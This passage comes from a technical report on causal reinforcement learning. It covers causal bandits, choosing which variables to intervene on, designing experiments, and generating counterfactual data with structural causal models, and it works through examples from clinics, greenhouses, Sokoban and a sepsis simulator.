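| Patient | Treatment 0: recovered | Score | Treatment 1: recovered | Score | Agent gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 31 of 78 | 0.741 | 2 of 22 | 0.739 | treatment 0 |
| 102 | 31 of 79 | 0.735 | 2 of 22 | 0.739 | treatment 1 |
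| 103 | 31 of 79 | 0.735 | 2 of 23 | 0.722 | treatment 0 |

One failure sent the agent back to the weaker drug, but only for one patient. The next table compares the three strategies by expected lost recoveries. The UCB column is approximate because it holds each drug's average at its true rate.

| Patients | Coin toss throughout | 40-patient trial, then commit | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 6 | 7 |
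| 1,000 | 150 | 9 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 39 | 47 |
| 100,000 | 15,000 | 333 | 70 |

The short trial does well until its 1.1 per cent risk of a permanent mistake starts to dominate. UCB never commits, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The proven limit is

R(T) ≤ 8 Σ ln(T)/Δ_x + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_x

where the sums run over the inferior actions and Δ_x is how far x falls short of the best. For 1,000 patients this allows 186 lost recoveries, more than the coin toss loses, so the formula is a guide to how regret grows and not to its size. In Bareinboim and colleagues' simulations, a trial of exactly the right length beat UCB by a small margin, but UCB generally won when the length had to be a guess. Prior logs can shorten UCB's search further by ruling out some actions before it starts.

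### When one trial informs several actions

UCB treats every action as a separate puzzle. With a causal diagram, a trial of one action can also provide evidence about others.

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) describes a farmer whose harvest depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can afford to control at most one of them, for example with heat lamps, fertiliser or irrigation. Each factor has two settings, so she has six interventions to compare, plus the option of leaving all three alone. If she divides 60 seasons as evenly as possible among these seven options, each gets eight or nine.

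But if the three factors vary independently and no hidden cause links them to the harvest, a naturally warm season is as informative about warmth as one warmed by heat lamps. The farmer can observe for 30 seasons without intervening. If each setting occurs half the time, she sees each of the six about 15 times. She then has 30 seasons left to test any settings that rarely occur by themselves.

Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm works this way for any number N of such factors. They measure its performance by simple regret, which is the gap between the best action and the one the algorithm finally recommends. Up to logarithmic terms, the simple regret after T rounds is proportional to √(m/T), whereas a method that ignores the diagram achieves √(N/T) at best. Here m is the smallest number such that at most m factors have a setting that occurs less than one time in m. If all settings are equally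 common, m is 2. If one setting of every factor never occurs naturally, m equals N and watching brings no advantage.

With 50 balanced factors, the formulas imply about one-fifth the error for the same number of rounds. In Lattimore and colleagues' simulations, the advantage shrank as m grew, and an ordinary method did better when m was large. Their algorithm uses rewards only for its final estimates, whereas the ordinary method stops testing actions that look bad.

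The diagram can also help when the action works through a recorded intermediate step. Suppose a coin now decides which patients in the earlier clinic get a recommendation to take the tablet. Eighty per cent of patients with a recommendation take it and 20 per cent of the others do, so half of all patients take it. Patients who take it without a recommendation still provide evidence of how well it works, so the agent can use every patient's data to estimate the effect of always recommending it. The agent gives tablet-takers a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With recovery rates of 0.60 and 0.40 respectively, the estimate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.56, which is correct.

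Lattimore and colleagues extend this weighting to any known diagram and choose the mix of experiments in advance to make the worst estimate as precise as possible. But the agent must already know how each action changes the reward's direct causes, which in the clinic means the 80 and 20 per cent. Earlier experiments with a different outcome could supply these figures.

### Which variables are worth setting

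When a system has several variables that an agent could control, controlling all of them can produce worse results than controlling only some. An existing mechanism may set a variable in response to something the agent can't see, and an agent that takes over that variable loses the response.

One of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples fits a greenhouse with an automatic valve. X₁ is the setting on the controller, X₂ is the position of the valve, and U is the water pressure, which is high or low with equal probability and which the agent can't observe. With ⊕ again meaning "exactly one of the two", the equations are

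X₂ = X₁ ⊕ U

Y = X₂ ⊕ U

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = X₁. If the agent sets the controller to 1, the valve compensates for the pressure and the plants always do well. If the agent moves the valve itself, the valve no longer responds to pressure, and the plants do well half the time whichever position the agent chooses. They also do well only half the time if the agent sets both the controller and the valve, however long it practises.

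The agent has nine options here: do nothing, set one variable (four ways) or set both (four ways). The diagram shows that it doesn't need to try five of them. Once the agent fixes the valve, the controller has no effect, so setting both gives the same results as setting the valve alone. Doing nothing gives an average over the controller's settings, which cannot be better than the best setting. But the diagram doesn't show whether it is better to set the controller or the valve. If the reward were X₂ + U, the diagram would be the same, and setting the valve to 1 would give an average reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for either controller setting.

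Lee and Bareinboim, in *Structural Causal Bandits*, turned this reasoning into a test that works for any diagram. To check whether a set of variables is worth setting:

1. Remove all arrows into the variables in the set, including dashed ones.
2. Start a group that contains only the reward.
3. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the group, and everything those variables affect on the way to the reward. Repeat until the group stops growing.
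4. List the direct causes of the group that lie outside it. The set passes if it is identical to this list.

In the greenhouse, the valve and the reward share a hidden cause. If the agent sets nothing, the group grows to include the valve, and the list contains the controller. Setting nothing therefore fails the test because the list isn't empty, while setting only the controller passes. If the agent sets the valve, the group contains only the reward and the list contains only the valve, so setting the valve alone passes and setting both the valve and the controller fails. Lee and Bareinboim prove that the test keeps exactly the sets that could be the single best choice in some environment with that diagram.

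When no hidden cause connects the reward with anything that affects it, the only option worth keeping is to intervene on all of the reward's direct causes together. Leaving a dashed arrow out of the diagram can therefore eliminate the best option. An engineer who forgot the dashed arrow between the valve and the reward would keep the valve and discard the controller, the only variable that achieves a perfect result. Occasionally testing discarded options protects against such mistakes and requires few extra trials.

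Lee and Bareinboim tested the method on a simulated system with five controllable variables. The agents used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average for each option from the evidence so far and takes the option with the highest draw. These are their results after 10,000 rounds:

| Options considered | Number | Cumulative regret | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets that pass the test | 16 | 91 | 99% |
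| Sets with no irrelevant variable | 75 | 472 | 97% |
| Every combination | 243 | 1,469 | 85% |
| All variables at once | 32 | 2,785 | 0% |

The first agent's regret was about a sixteenth of the third's, roughly in proportion to the number of inferior options each had to try. The last agent considered far fewer options than the third but did worst, because the best option wasn't among them.

Pruning also works well with sharing evidence between actions, which means using each trial to update the estimates for other actions. In another simulation of 10,000 rounds, Bareinboim and colleagues report a regret of 656 for trying every combination, 359 for the pruned set, and 281 for the pruned set with shared evidence.

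### Why controlling everything can fail for ever

The choice becomes harder when an agent can also look at some variables before it sets others. Lee and Bareinboim, in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, call a choice of which variables to set, and what to look at before setting each one, a policy scope. They use an example with two controllable variables, X₁ and X₂, and a context C that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden fair coin U₂ affects both X₂ and the reward. The equation for X₂ is

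X₂ = U₂ ⊕ X₁ ⊕ C

so X₂ equals U₂ whenever X₁ equals C. The reward is 1 if X₂ equals U₂ or if C is 1, and 0 otherwise. Left alone, X₁ equals C 80 per cent of the time.

- An agent that does nothing earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 per round.
- An agent that sets X₁ equal to C earns 1, because X₂ then always follows the hidden coin. (Always setting X₁ to 0 works equally well here, since the match matters only when C is 0.)
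- An agent that sets X₂ itself can match the hidden coin only half the time, so it earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

A standard contextual bandit, meaning a bandit that sees C before it acts, sets both X₁ and X₂ in every round. It therefore earns less than an agent that never touches anything. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated UCB agents in this environment:

| Scopes the agent considers | Cumulative regret |
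|---|---|
| Those left after full pruning | 49.60 |
| Those with no redundant actions or inputs | 195.03 |
| All 15 (brute force) | 1,134.84 |
| Only "set both variables, using C" | 3,198.42 |

The brute-force agent is slow, but it eventually finds the best policy because its 15 scopes include the right one. The contextual bandit never finds it, however much data it collects, because the best policy relies on the link between X₂ and the hidden coin, and setting X₂ breaks that link. Every policy available to the bandit earns exactly 0.75, so it loses 0.25 per round, and a regret of 3,198 corresponds to about 12,800 rounds. Giving the agent the option to leave a variable alone fixes this.

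Nobody has found a complete test like the four-step one for scopes with context. The best variable to set can also depend on what the agent can observe. In an example from *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025), one variable is superior to another only if the agent can see a third before acting.

### Experiments that reveal the causal structure

If the causal diagram is unknown, the agent can choose experiments to learn it. Logged data often narrows the possibilities first. For example, suppose three variables A, B and C have no hidden common causes, and A and C are related overall but unrelated among cases with the same B. Three diagrams fit this pattern: A → B → C, A ← B ← C, and A ← B → C.

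If the agent sets A, it learns only whether the first diagram is right, because B and C respond in that diagram but not in the others. The agent should set B instead, because that distinguishes all three diagrams. Only C responds in the first, only A in the second, and both in the third.

An agent can make such choices automatically by scoring each experiment on its expected information, the average reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the diagram. If the three diagrams are equally likely and the agent repeats each experiment until the response is clear, setting B gives an expected log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and setting A gives 0.92 bits.

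A single noisy trial provides much less. For an experiment with a yes-or-no outcome, the score is

H(average p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of "yes" under each candidate diagram, and the averages weight each diagram by its current probability. The three clinics make a good test because they have identical logs but different diagrams. Treatment and hidden age both affect recovery in the first clinic, only treatment does in the second, and only age does in the third.

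| Experiment on one patient | Recovery rate in clinics 1, 2 and 3 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Impose treatment 0 | 0.4, 0, 0.1 | 0.170 bits |
| Impose treatment 1 | 0.1, 0.125, 0.1 | 0.001 bits |

If the agent starts with equal probabilities, a patient on treatment 0 provides about 170 times as much information as one on treatment 1. If the patient on treatment 0 recovers, the agent can rule out the second clinic, and the probability of the first rises to 0.8. If the patient does not recover, the probabilities shift only to 0.24, 0.40 and 0.36.

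Learning more about the diagram doesn't always improve the agent's decision. After one recovery, the agent still doesn't know whether it is in the first clinic or the third, but treatment 0 is at least as good in both. If these are the only candidates, the agent can choose treatment 0 without further experiments, whereas an agent that seeks information for its own sake would keep experimenting.

Learning a large causal diagram may take few experiments. Lattimore and colleagues cite a result by Hu, Li and Vetta that, once logged data have narrowed the possible diagrams, the average number of experiments grows only with log(log n) for n variables, so squaring the number of variables adds only a fixed amount to that average. However, each experiment may have to set many variables at once, which is easier in a simulator than in a hospital. Lattimore and colleagues expect learning the diagram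 and the rewards together to be much harder without a large amount of logged data.

### Learning to experiment by watching

An agent can learn how to experiment from recordings of others doing so. Suppose experts have three switches, one of which lights a lamp. They try each switch in turn and then keep using the one that works, which in the recordings is always the first or the second. An agent that has learned this strategy by imitating them will also succeed when the third switch is the right one, even though that switch never works in the recordings.

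Cloning is safer here than in the earlier driving examples. The experts start out knowing no more than the clone, so their choices depend only on recorded results. An expert who already knew the answer would skip the tests, and the clone would learn to skip them too and guess with confidence.

In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues found that agents trained only by imitation could discover and use causal links that appeared nowhere in their training data, provided they were free to intervene during testing. In a more complex visual environment, the agents needed explanations in words alongside the demonstrations. Language models could also apply an experimental strategy after seeing a few worked examples with explanations. In all these cases, the demonstrations supplied the strategy, which is different from designing a good experiment for a problem where the usual strategy fails, such as a lamp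 that lights only when two switches are on at once.

### How experiments go wrong

An experiment removes confounding only if people carry out the actions it assigns. Suppose a coin flip assigns half of the first clinic's patients to treatment 0, but the doctors give treatment 1 to half of the patients in this group who would normally have received it. Of every 100 patients assigned to treatment 0, 60 receive it and 20 of those recover. The recovery rate of these 60 is 0.33 instead of 0.4, because they include too many of the oldest patients. If the doctors overruled every assignment they disagreed with, the rate would be zero, as in the original log.

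The warning sign is a mismatch between assigned and actual treatments, which is visible only if the records contain both. Comparing patients by assignment still correctly measures the effect of assigning a treatment that doctors may overrule, and gives 0.25 for treatment 0 and 0.10 for treatment 1.

Hidden changes over time can bias an adaptive experiment even if everyone follows the assignments. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and the recovery rate under both rises from 0.3 to 0.5 halfway through because a mild season begins. In the first half, the agent gives each drug to 100 patients. Drug A happens to lead slightly, so in the second half the agent gives it to 160 patients and drug B to 40. The expected overall recovery rates are then 110/260 = 0.42 for A and 50/140 = 0.36 for B, only because a larger share of A's patients were treated in the mild season. A simultaneous change in both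 drugs' results suggests this problem. Comparing the drugs within each period removes the bias, as long as the agent keeps giving both.

An agent that explores too little can settle permanently on a worse action because of chance early results. If an agent tries each of the first clinic's drugs once and then always picks the one with the higher average, this happens whenever treatment 0 fails on its first patient and treatment 1 succeeds, which is 6 per cent of runs. Treatment 0's average is then zero, and treatment 1's stays above zero because of that first success, so the agent gives treatment 1, the worse drug, for ever. Its records would show only one trial of treatment 0 and an average for it that hasn't changed since. UCB's bonus is meant to prevent this.

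Cost and harm rule out many other trials. Bareinboim and colleagues cite an estimate that trials for drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016 cost a median of $41,117 per patient. At that price, a trial large enough to distinguish treatment 1's logged recovery rate of 0.125 from its true rate of 0.1 would need about 1,300 patients and cost about $53 million. Adaptive methods reduce the harm. UCB would give the worse drug to about 77 of the clinic's first 1,000 patients, compared with 500 for a coin toss. But no ethics committee would let an agent assign even a few people to smoke.

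## Generating counterfactual data from a model

When a trial would be too expensive or harmful, an agent can use a model to work out how a past case would have gone under another action. One log can yield thousands of these counterfactual cases with very little computation. They are only as accurate as the model, though, and experiments can check only part of the model.

### Three steps on one logged day

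Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. The inventory shop is a convenient example because we have its equations. The manager's order is X = S ⊕ D and the profit is Y = S ⊕ X ⊕ D ⊕ F, where D is the hidden disturbance and F is the price fluctuation. Suppose the log for one day shows a full shelf (S = 1), no order (X = 0) and no profit (Y = 0). Would an order have made a profit that day?

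1. Infer the hidden causes. The manager's equation gives 0 = 1 ⊕ D, so there was a disturbance (D = 1). The profit equation then gives 0 = 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ F, so there was no price fluctuation (F = 0).
2. Change the action. Replace the manager's equation with X = 1 and leave everything else alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. Y = 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, so an order would have made a profit.

This record fixes both hidden causes exactly. More often a record only narrows them down, and the third step then gives a probability.

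An ordinary world model, such as Dreamer 4's, skips the first step. To evaluate an order on a full shelf, it draws a new disturbance and fluctuation, and predicts a profit 82 per cent of the time. That figure is right for a future day with a full shelf, but on the logged day an order would certainly have made a profit. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the difference in Bayesian terms. Ordinary model-based learning draws the hidden causes from a fixed prior, while the counterfactual calculation draws them from a posterior conditioned on the record. In a longer episode, the agent infers each day's hidden causes and replays them in order, even after the new actions have changed the stock level.

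Applied to 100 typical days with a full shelf, the three steps give the following results:

| Days | Recorded order | Recorded profit | Hidden causes | Profit with an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | no | no | disturbance only | yes |
| 9 | no | yes | disturbance and fluctuation | no |
| 9 | yes | no | neither | no |
| 1 | yes | yes | fluctuation only | yes |

An order would have paid on 82 of the 100 days, and a trial of ordering would give the same rate. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that whenever the model is correct, counterfactual outcomes averaged over the log equal the average outcome of imposing the action. The shop's log alone could not give the 82 per cent figure, which came from the model's equations, including the one for the manager's habits.

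### Two models that no experiment can separate

Suppose a player chooses action 0 or 1, and a hidden fair coin U, also 0 or 1, affects whether the player wins (Y = 1). In one model, Y equals U whichever action the player takes. In the other, Y equals U under action 0 and 1 − U under action 1.

| Model | Win rate, action 0 | Win rate, action 1 | A winner under action 0 would, under action 1, have |
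|---|---|---|---|
| Y equals U | 0.5 | 0.5 | won |
| Y equals U, flipped when X is 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | lost |

A trial with a million players would show half of them winning under each action, so it could not distinguish the two models. Action 1 could also flip the coin for only some players, and any flip probability from 0 to 1 would fit the same experimental results. If the probability were 30 per cent, then 30 per cent of the logged winners would have lost under the other action.

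Working out what a particular winner would have got under the other action therefore requires an added assumption about how the outcomes of the two actions are related. The models' disagreement does not affect the choice of the better action, because action 1 has a win rate of one half in both.

### Replaying real puzzles with a new policy

Buesing and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing an environment where the only relevant chance event happens at the start. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Their version has a ten-by-ten grid, three boxes and 50 steps per episode. At every step, each tile outside a small window around the player appears blank with probability 0.9. The hidden cause is the starting layout, which, once fixed, gives every move a definite result.

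The first experiment used logs from a player who moved at random to evaluate three policies, ranging from almost perfect to almost random. The ordinary method trained a network to generate starting layouts and ran each policy on them. The counterfactual method used the log to infer which layout the random player had faced, then ran the policy on that layout. Buesing and colleagues varied how much of each episode was available for this inference, from 0 to 50 steps.

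With no steps, the method is the same as the ordinary one, and its errors were large. A solvable layout has to meet many constraints, and the network's layouts often broke them, so good policies failed on puzzles that nobody could solve. With all 50 steps, the inferred layouts were reliable and the estimates accurate. Importance weighting had relative errors above 0.8 for all three policies, because a random player almost never does what a good one would.

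Buesing and colleagues then used the same idea to train a policy, a method they call counterfactually guided policy search. For each real episode, the program inferred one layout, generated ten new attempts at it and updated the policy towards the attempts with high rewards. The resulting policy beat one trained on invented layouts and one trained on layouts guessed from the first observation alone.

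Both experiments made the task much easier for the programs, which had the true rules of movement and reward. The network that inferred layouts was trained on examples showing the true layout, and the attempts came partly from an already trained expert policy. The gain is still instructive because it came from real layouts in the log that the network could not generate. Buesing and colleagues also show that guided policy search, an earlier method from robotics, is a special case of their method in which the hidden causes are the coefficients of a linear model of movement.

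### The Gumbel-max model

Patients, unlike boxes, can respond to the same treatment in the same recorded state in different ways. The model then needs a rule that ties chance under one action to chance under another. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how much depends on this rule. Their example has four possible next states, with these probabilities:

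| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Other action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to generate such outcomes is to lay the states end to end on a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and draw a random point. Suppose the patient went to state 2. If the states are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, and any point in that range gives state 3 under the other action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same range gives state 4. The order does not affect the probabilities, so it cannot be learned from data.

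The first answer is also odd because the other action supposedly moves the patient from state 2 to state 3, even though it leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged and makes state 3 less likely. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition called counterfactual stability. A case that ended in state i could have ended in state j only if the other action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Here the factors for states 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5, so a patient seen in state 2 could only have ended in state 2 or state 4 under the other action.

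The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each state j a score, log p_j + g_j, where p_j is the state's probability and g_j is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The state with the highest score becomes the next state, and this rule selects each state j with probability p_j. To compute a counterfactual, the program draws random numbers that give the recorded state the highest score. It then keeps those numbers, substitutes the other action's probabilities and selects the state that now has the highest score.

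For the patient in state 2, this gives a 77 per cent chance of staying there and a 23 per cent chance of moving to state 4. But the stability condition alone doesn't determine these figures. Another rule could leave everyone where they were whenever the probabilities allow it, so that state 4 gains only the patients whom states 1 and 3 lose. This rule also satisfies the condition and gives the same probabilities as the first rule for each action.

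| Rule | Where the patient in state 2 would have gone |
|---|---|
| Line, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | state 3 for certain |
| Line, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | state 4 for certain |
| Gumbel-max | state 2 (77%) or state 4 (23%) |
| As few changes as possible | state 2 for certain |

The Gumbel-max assumption is convenient and avoids odd answers. It works with any model that has discrete states and known probabilities, and it turns them into individual counterfactuals without further data. However, it implies an untestable claim about individuals. With only two outcomes, stability means that an action with a higher success rate never harms anyone whom the other action would have helped. This is true in the first clinic, where treatment 0 cures everyone treatment 1 cures, but false in the altered version from the start of the report, which has the same log and trial results. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov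 Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) treats the choice of causal model as a source of uncertainty alongside the shortage of data, which is more cautious than committing to one rule.

### A sepsis simulator

Oberst and Sontag tested the model on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and the available treatments are antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, and ventilation. A patient dies if at least three of the four measurements are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

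The simulated doctors used all this information to follow the best possible policy, but took a random action 5 per cent of the time. Their log covered 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each. Oberst and Sontag removed glucose and diabetes from the log, learned transition probabilities from what remained, and calculated the policy that looked best under those probabilities.

Importance weighting, ordinary rollouts and Gumbel-max counterfactuals all gave the learned policy a higher score than the doctors. A test on 1,000 new simulated patients showed that the policy did worse than the doctors. The counterfactuals used the same transition probabilities as the rollouts, so they had the same error.

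In Oberst and Sontag's experiment, counterfactual histories helped to find a flaw in a learned policy. The program generated five histories for each logged patient. Ten per cent of the patients had died but would most often have gone home under the learned policy, and a doctor could read their full files. In the file that Oberst and Sontag show, glucose was dangerously low at the moments when the policy would have stopped treatment. The model had no glucose data, and had learned that patients whose other three measurements are normal usually go home once treatment stops. The counterfactuals served here to pick out files for review, which is a more modest use than estimating how good a policy is.

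### Adding invented cases to the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation uses the same calculation to enlarge a dataset. The program takes each recorded transition (a state, an action and the next state), works out what the next state would have been under a different action, and adds the result to the agent's training data.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, learn the equations from data instead of assuming them. One network generates the next state from the current state, the action and a noise value. A second estimates the noise from the next state. Both improve through competition with a third network, which is trained to tell their results apart.

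They prove that the counterfactual is identifiable if the noise is independent of the state and action, and the next state always rises or always falls as the noise increases. The counterfactual outcome has the same percentile as the observed one. Suppose blood pressure after drug A averages 120 with a standard deviation of 10, and one patient reaches 130, which is one standard deviation above average. If drug B gives an average of 110 with a standard deviation of 5, the same patient would have reached 115, also one standard deviation above average.

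The theorem needs a stronger condition than the one Lu and colleagues state. They require that, for each action, the next state either always rises or always falls as the noise increases, but the direction must also be the same for every action. If more noise raises blood pressure under drug A and lowers it under drug B, the patient would have reached 105 instead. The flipped coin example has the same problem, with a win as the outcome instead of a number. Their software can enforce a common direction, but this assumes something about patients that the data can't confirm. The percentile argument also applies only when the state is a single number. When the state has several numbers, noise can mix them differently under different actions, as in the earlier example of the rotated cloud.

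Lu and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They added noise, allowed eleven push strengths and recorded between 50 and 250 short episodes of random actions. An agent trained on both real and counterfactual transitions earned more reward than each of six alternatives at every dataset size, and its lead was clearest with few episodes. A version that sorted the data into groups did even better when gravity differed between episodes.

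Lu and colleagues also applied the method to the records of 15,656 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They estimated that the learned policy had a higher value than the doctors' policy, but acknowledge that they did not test it on patients. The sepsis simulator shows how unreliable such an estimate is when the doctors may have used information that the model lacks.

### Recombining parts that did not interact

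An agent can invent some cases without predicting anything, by combining parts of recorded transitions. If two objects are too far apart to affect each other, the agent can take one object's motion from one recording and the other's from a second. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) call their version CoDA in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. With m independent parts, n recorded transitions give up to nᵐ combinations, so 100 transitions with two parts give up to 10,000, of which 9,900 are new.

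A combination is valid under two conditions. The parts must not interact in either recording or in the new combination, and each part must follow the same rules of motion in all three. Take two balls on a straight track:

| | Ball A rolls | Ball B rolls |
|---|---|---|
| First recording | from 2 to 3 | from 9 to 8 |
| Second recording | from 6 to 7 | from 3 to 2 |

The balls never meet in either recording. We can also combine ball A from the second recording with ball B from the first without a problem. But if we combine ball A from the first with ball B from the second, A rolls from 2 to 3 while B rolls from 3 to 2, so they pass through each other, where real balls would have collided. CoDA therefore checks every proposed combination for interactions and discards this one.

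The second condition rules out a subtler error. Suppose a robot moves in two rooms, one with an icy floor and one with a dry floor. Pairing the icy floor with a movement recorded in the dry room gives a false result. The error is easy to miss because the floor never changes within either room, so it seems to have no bearing on how the robot moves.

Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on a version of the video game Pong, where the parts are the ball and the two paddles. The agents learned from fixed logs of different sizes. MBPO, a comparison method, added predictions from a set of seven learned models. CoDA added three recombined transitions for every real one. The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, over ten runs.

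| Real transitions | Real data only | With MBPO | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 87.8 |

CoDA helped about as much as doubling the real data. In another test, with bouncing shapes, Pitis and colleagues used the same network in two ways. Using it only to detect which shapes were interacting helped the agent, but using it to predict where they would go worked poorly. It is often easier to tell whether two things affect each other than to predict what will happen to them. CoDA needs a state that already lists the objects separately, and it over-represents moments when objects aren't interacting because it can never recombine a collision.

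### How much information the extra cases carry

Ten thousand combinations built from 100 recordings provide less information than 10,000 recordings. Suppose each of two independent parts succeeds half the time. After 100 recordings, the estimated success rate of the first part has a standard error of 0.05. Recombination doesn't reduce this error, because it only repeats each of the 100 outcomes 100 times. An analyst who treated the combinations as separate evidence would wrongly report a standard error of 0.005.

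Recombination improves what the agent learns about the parts together. With 100 recordings, it estimates the chance that both parts succeed about as well as 150 recordings would without it. If each part succeeds only one time in ten, joint successes are rare in the log, and recombining the 100 recordings is as good as having over 500. The extra precision comes from assuming that the parts don't interact. If they do, the agent becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

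When a log is misleading because of confounding, a model that assumes no confounding can generate more data that misleads in the same way. In the shop's log, profit is equally rare for every combination of stock and order. A program like that of Lu and colleagues, which assumes the noise is independent of the state and action, would model profit as pure chance, and its counterfactuals would show that no order ever made a difference. It could generate 1,000 more days from 1,000 logged ones, but the new days would repeat the same misleading pattern.

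Buesing and colleagues show that when the model is right, inferring the noise gives the same average result as drawing it fresh, although Lu and colleagues suggest that fresh noise biases the estimates. The averages differ when the model has the wrong distribution of hidden causes, as with the Sokoban layouts. The two methods also differ in how much their results vary.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) builds a learning method on that second difference. Many agents learn by comparing an action's reward with the rewards of alternatives from the same state, then making the better actions more likely. The comparison is noisy if each alternative is simulated with different random events. The method therefore replays the alternatives with the random events of the real episode, so that whatever affects all the actions equally cancels out.

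They prove that the average update is correct under any structural causal model that matches the environment's transition probabilities, provided the model's counterfactuals are exact. The choice among these models affects only the variance of the updates. In the two-coin example, the actions have equal win rates, so the difference in reward between them should average zero.

| How the agent imagines the other action | Average difference | Variance |
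|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same coin, never flipped | 0 | 0 |
| Same coin, flipped by action 1 | 0 | 1 |

One counterfactual model removes all the noise and the other doubles it, but no experiment can show which is true. In general, the method helps when luck affects all actions similarly. When the agent compares four attempts at a time, Kim and colleagues guarantee an improvement over drawing fresh luck for each attempt if the standard deviation of the shared luck is at least 3.8 times that of the luck that differs between actions.

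Their main test used Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. They first trained an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into the next image. Running the model backwards on a real image recovers noise that would have produced that image. Running it forwards from the same noise but with a different action gives a counterfactual image, usually with the same obstacles. The table shows the average and spread over 15 training runs.

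| Source of the alternatives | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Real game, fresh obstacles | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Real game, same obstacles | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Learned model, fresh obstacles | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Learned model, same obstacles | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

The large spreads in the rows with fresh obstacles suggest that a few runs failed badly and account for much of the gap. That still favours the counterfactual method, because lower variance should make learning steadier. But it is unclear how much the method improves a typical run.

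*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach to learning from logs. It proves that its equation for counterfactual values is well posed for every compatible rule linking real and counterfactual transitions, not just the true one. Solving the equation is therefore no evidence that an agent has found the true rule.

### What robust agents must know

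An agent that copes well with many changes to its environment may already contain a causal model that could generate counterfactual data. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this for an agent that makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment variables that its reward depends on. Suppose the agent is told about every intervention on those variables and chooses optimally after each one. In almost all environments, its choices are then enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that affects the reward.

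The experimenter looks for the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns 1 for carrying an umbrella in rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. It takes the umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds one half. The experimenter tells it that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent switches to taking the umbrella at q = 0.375, the natural chance of rain r must satisfy 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, so the experimenter can infer from the agent's choices alone that r is 0.2. With more complex mixtures of interventions, the experimenter can also learn which variables affect which.

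A second theorem covers imperfect agents. When the loss of reward is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the reconstructed model may omit weak causal links. A third theorem proves the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

These theorems recover the effects of interventions, Pearl's second level, but not the rule that ties one person's outcomes together across actions. An agent could respond perfectly to every intervention in the coin game and still have no basis for saying whether a logged winner would have lost under a different action. The theorems also don't explain how an agent gets its causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data can't identify the causal model, an agent can't learn it from them, however strong the incentive. The theorems also require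 an agent to choose well after every possible change, which is far beyond what anyone has shown for a real agent.

Richens and Everitt's proofs leave out tasks in which actions change the state, though they expect the results to extend to such tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers these tasks for agents that see the whole state and can pursue long sequences of goals. It shows how to estimate the probability of each transition from the agent's choices. For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is optimal at sequences of up to 51 goals. Agents that optimize only for the next step need not contain a model of the transitions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. Transition probabilities are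 enough to generate rollouts with fresh noise, but replaying a particular episode would still require a further assumption, such as Gumbel-max.

### Checking a model against new interventions

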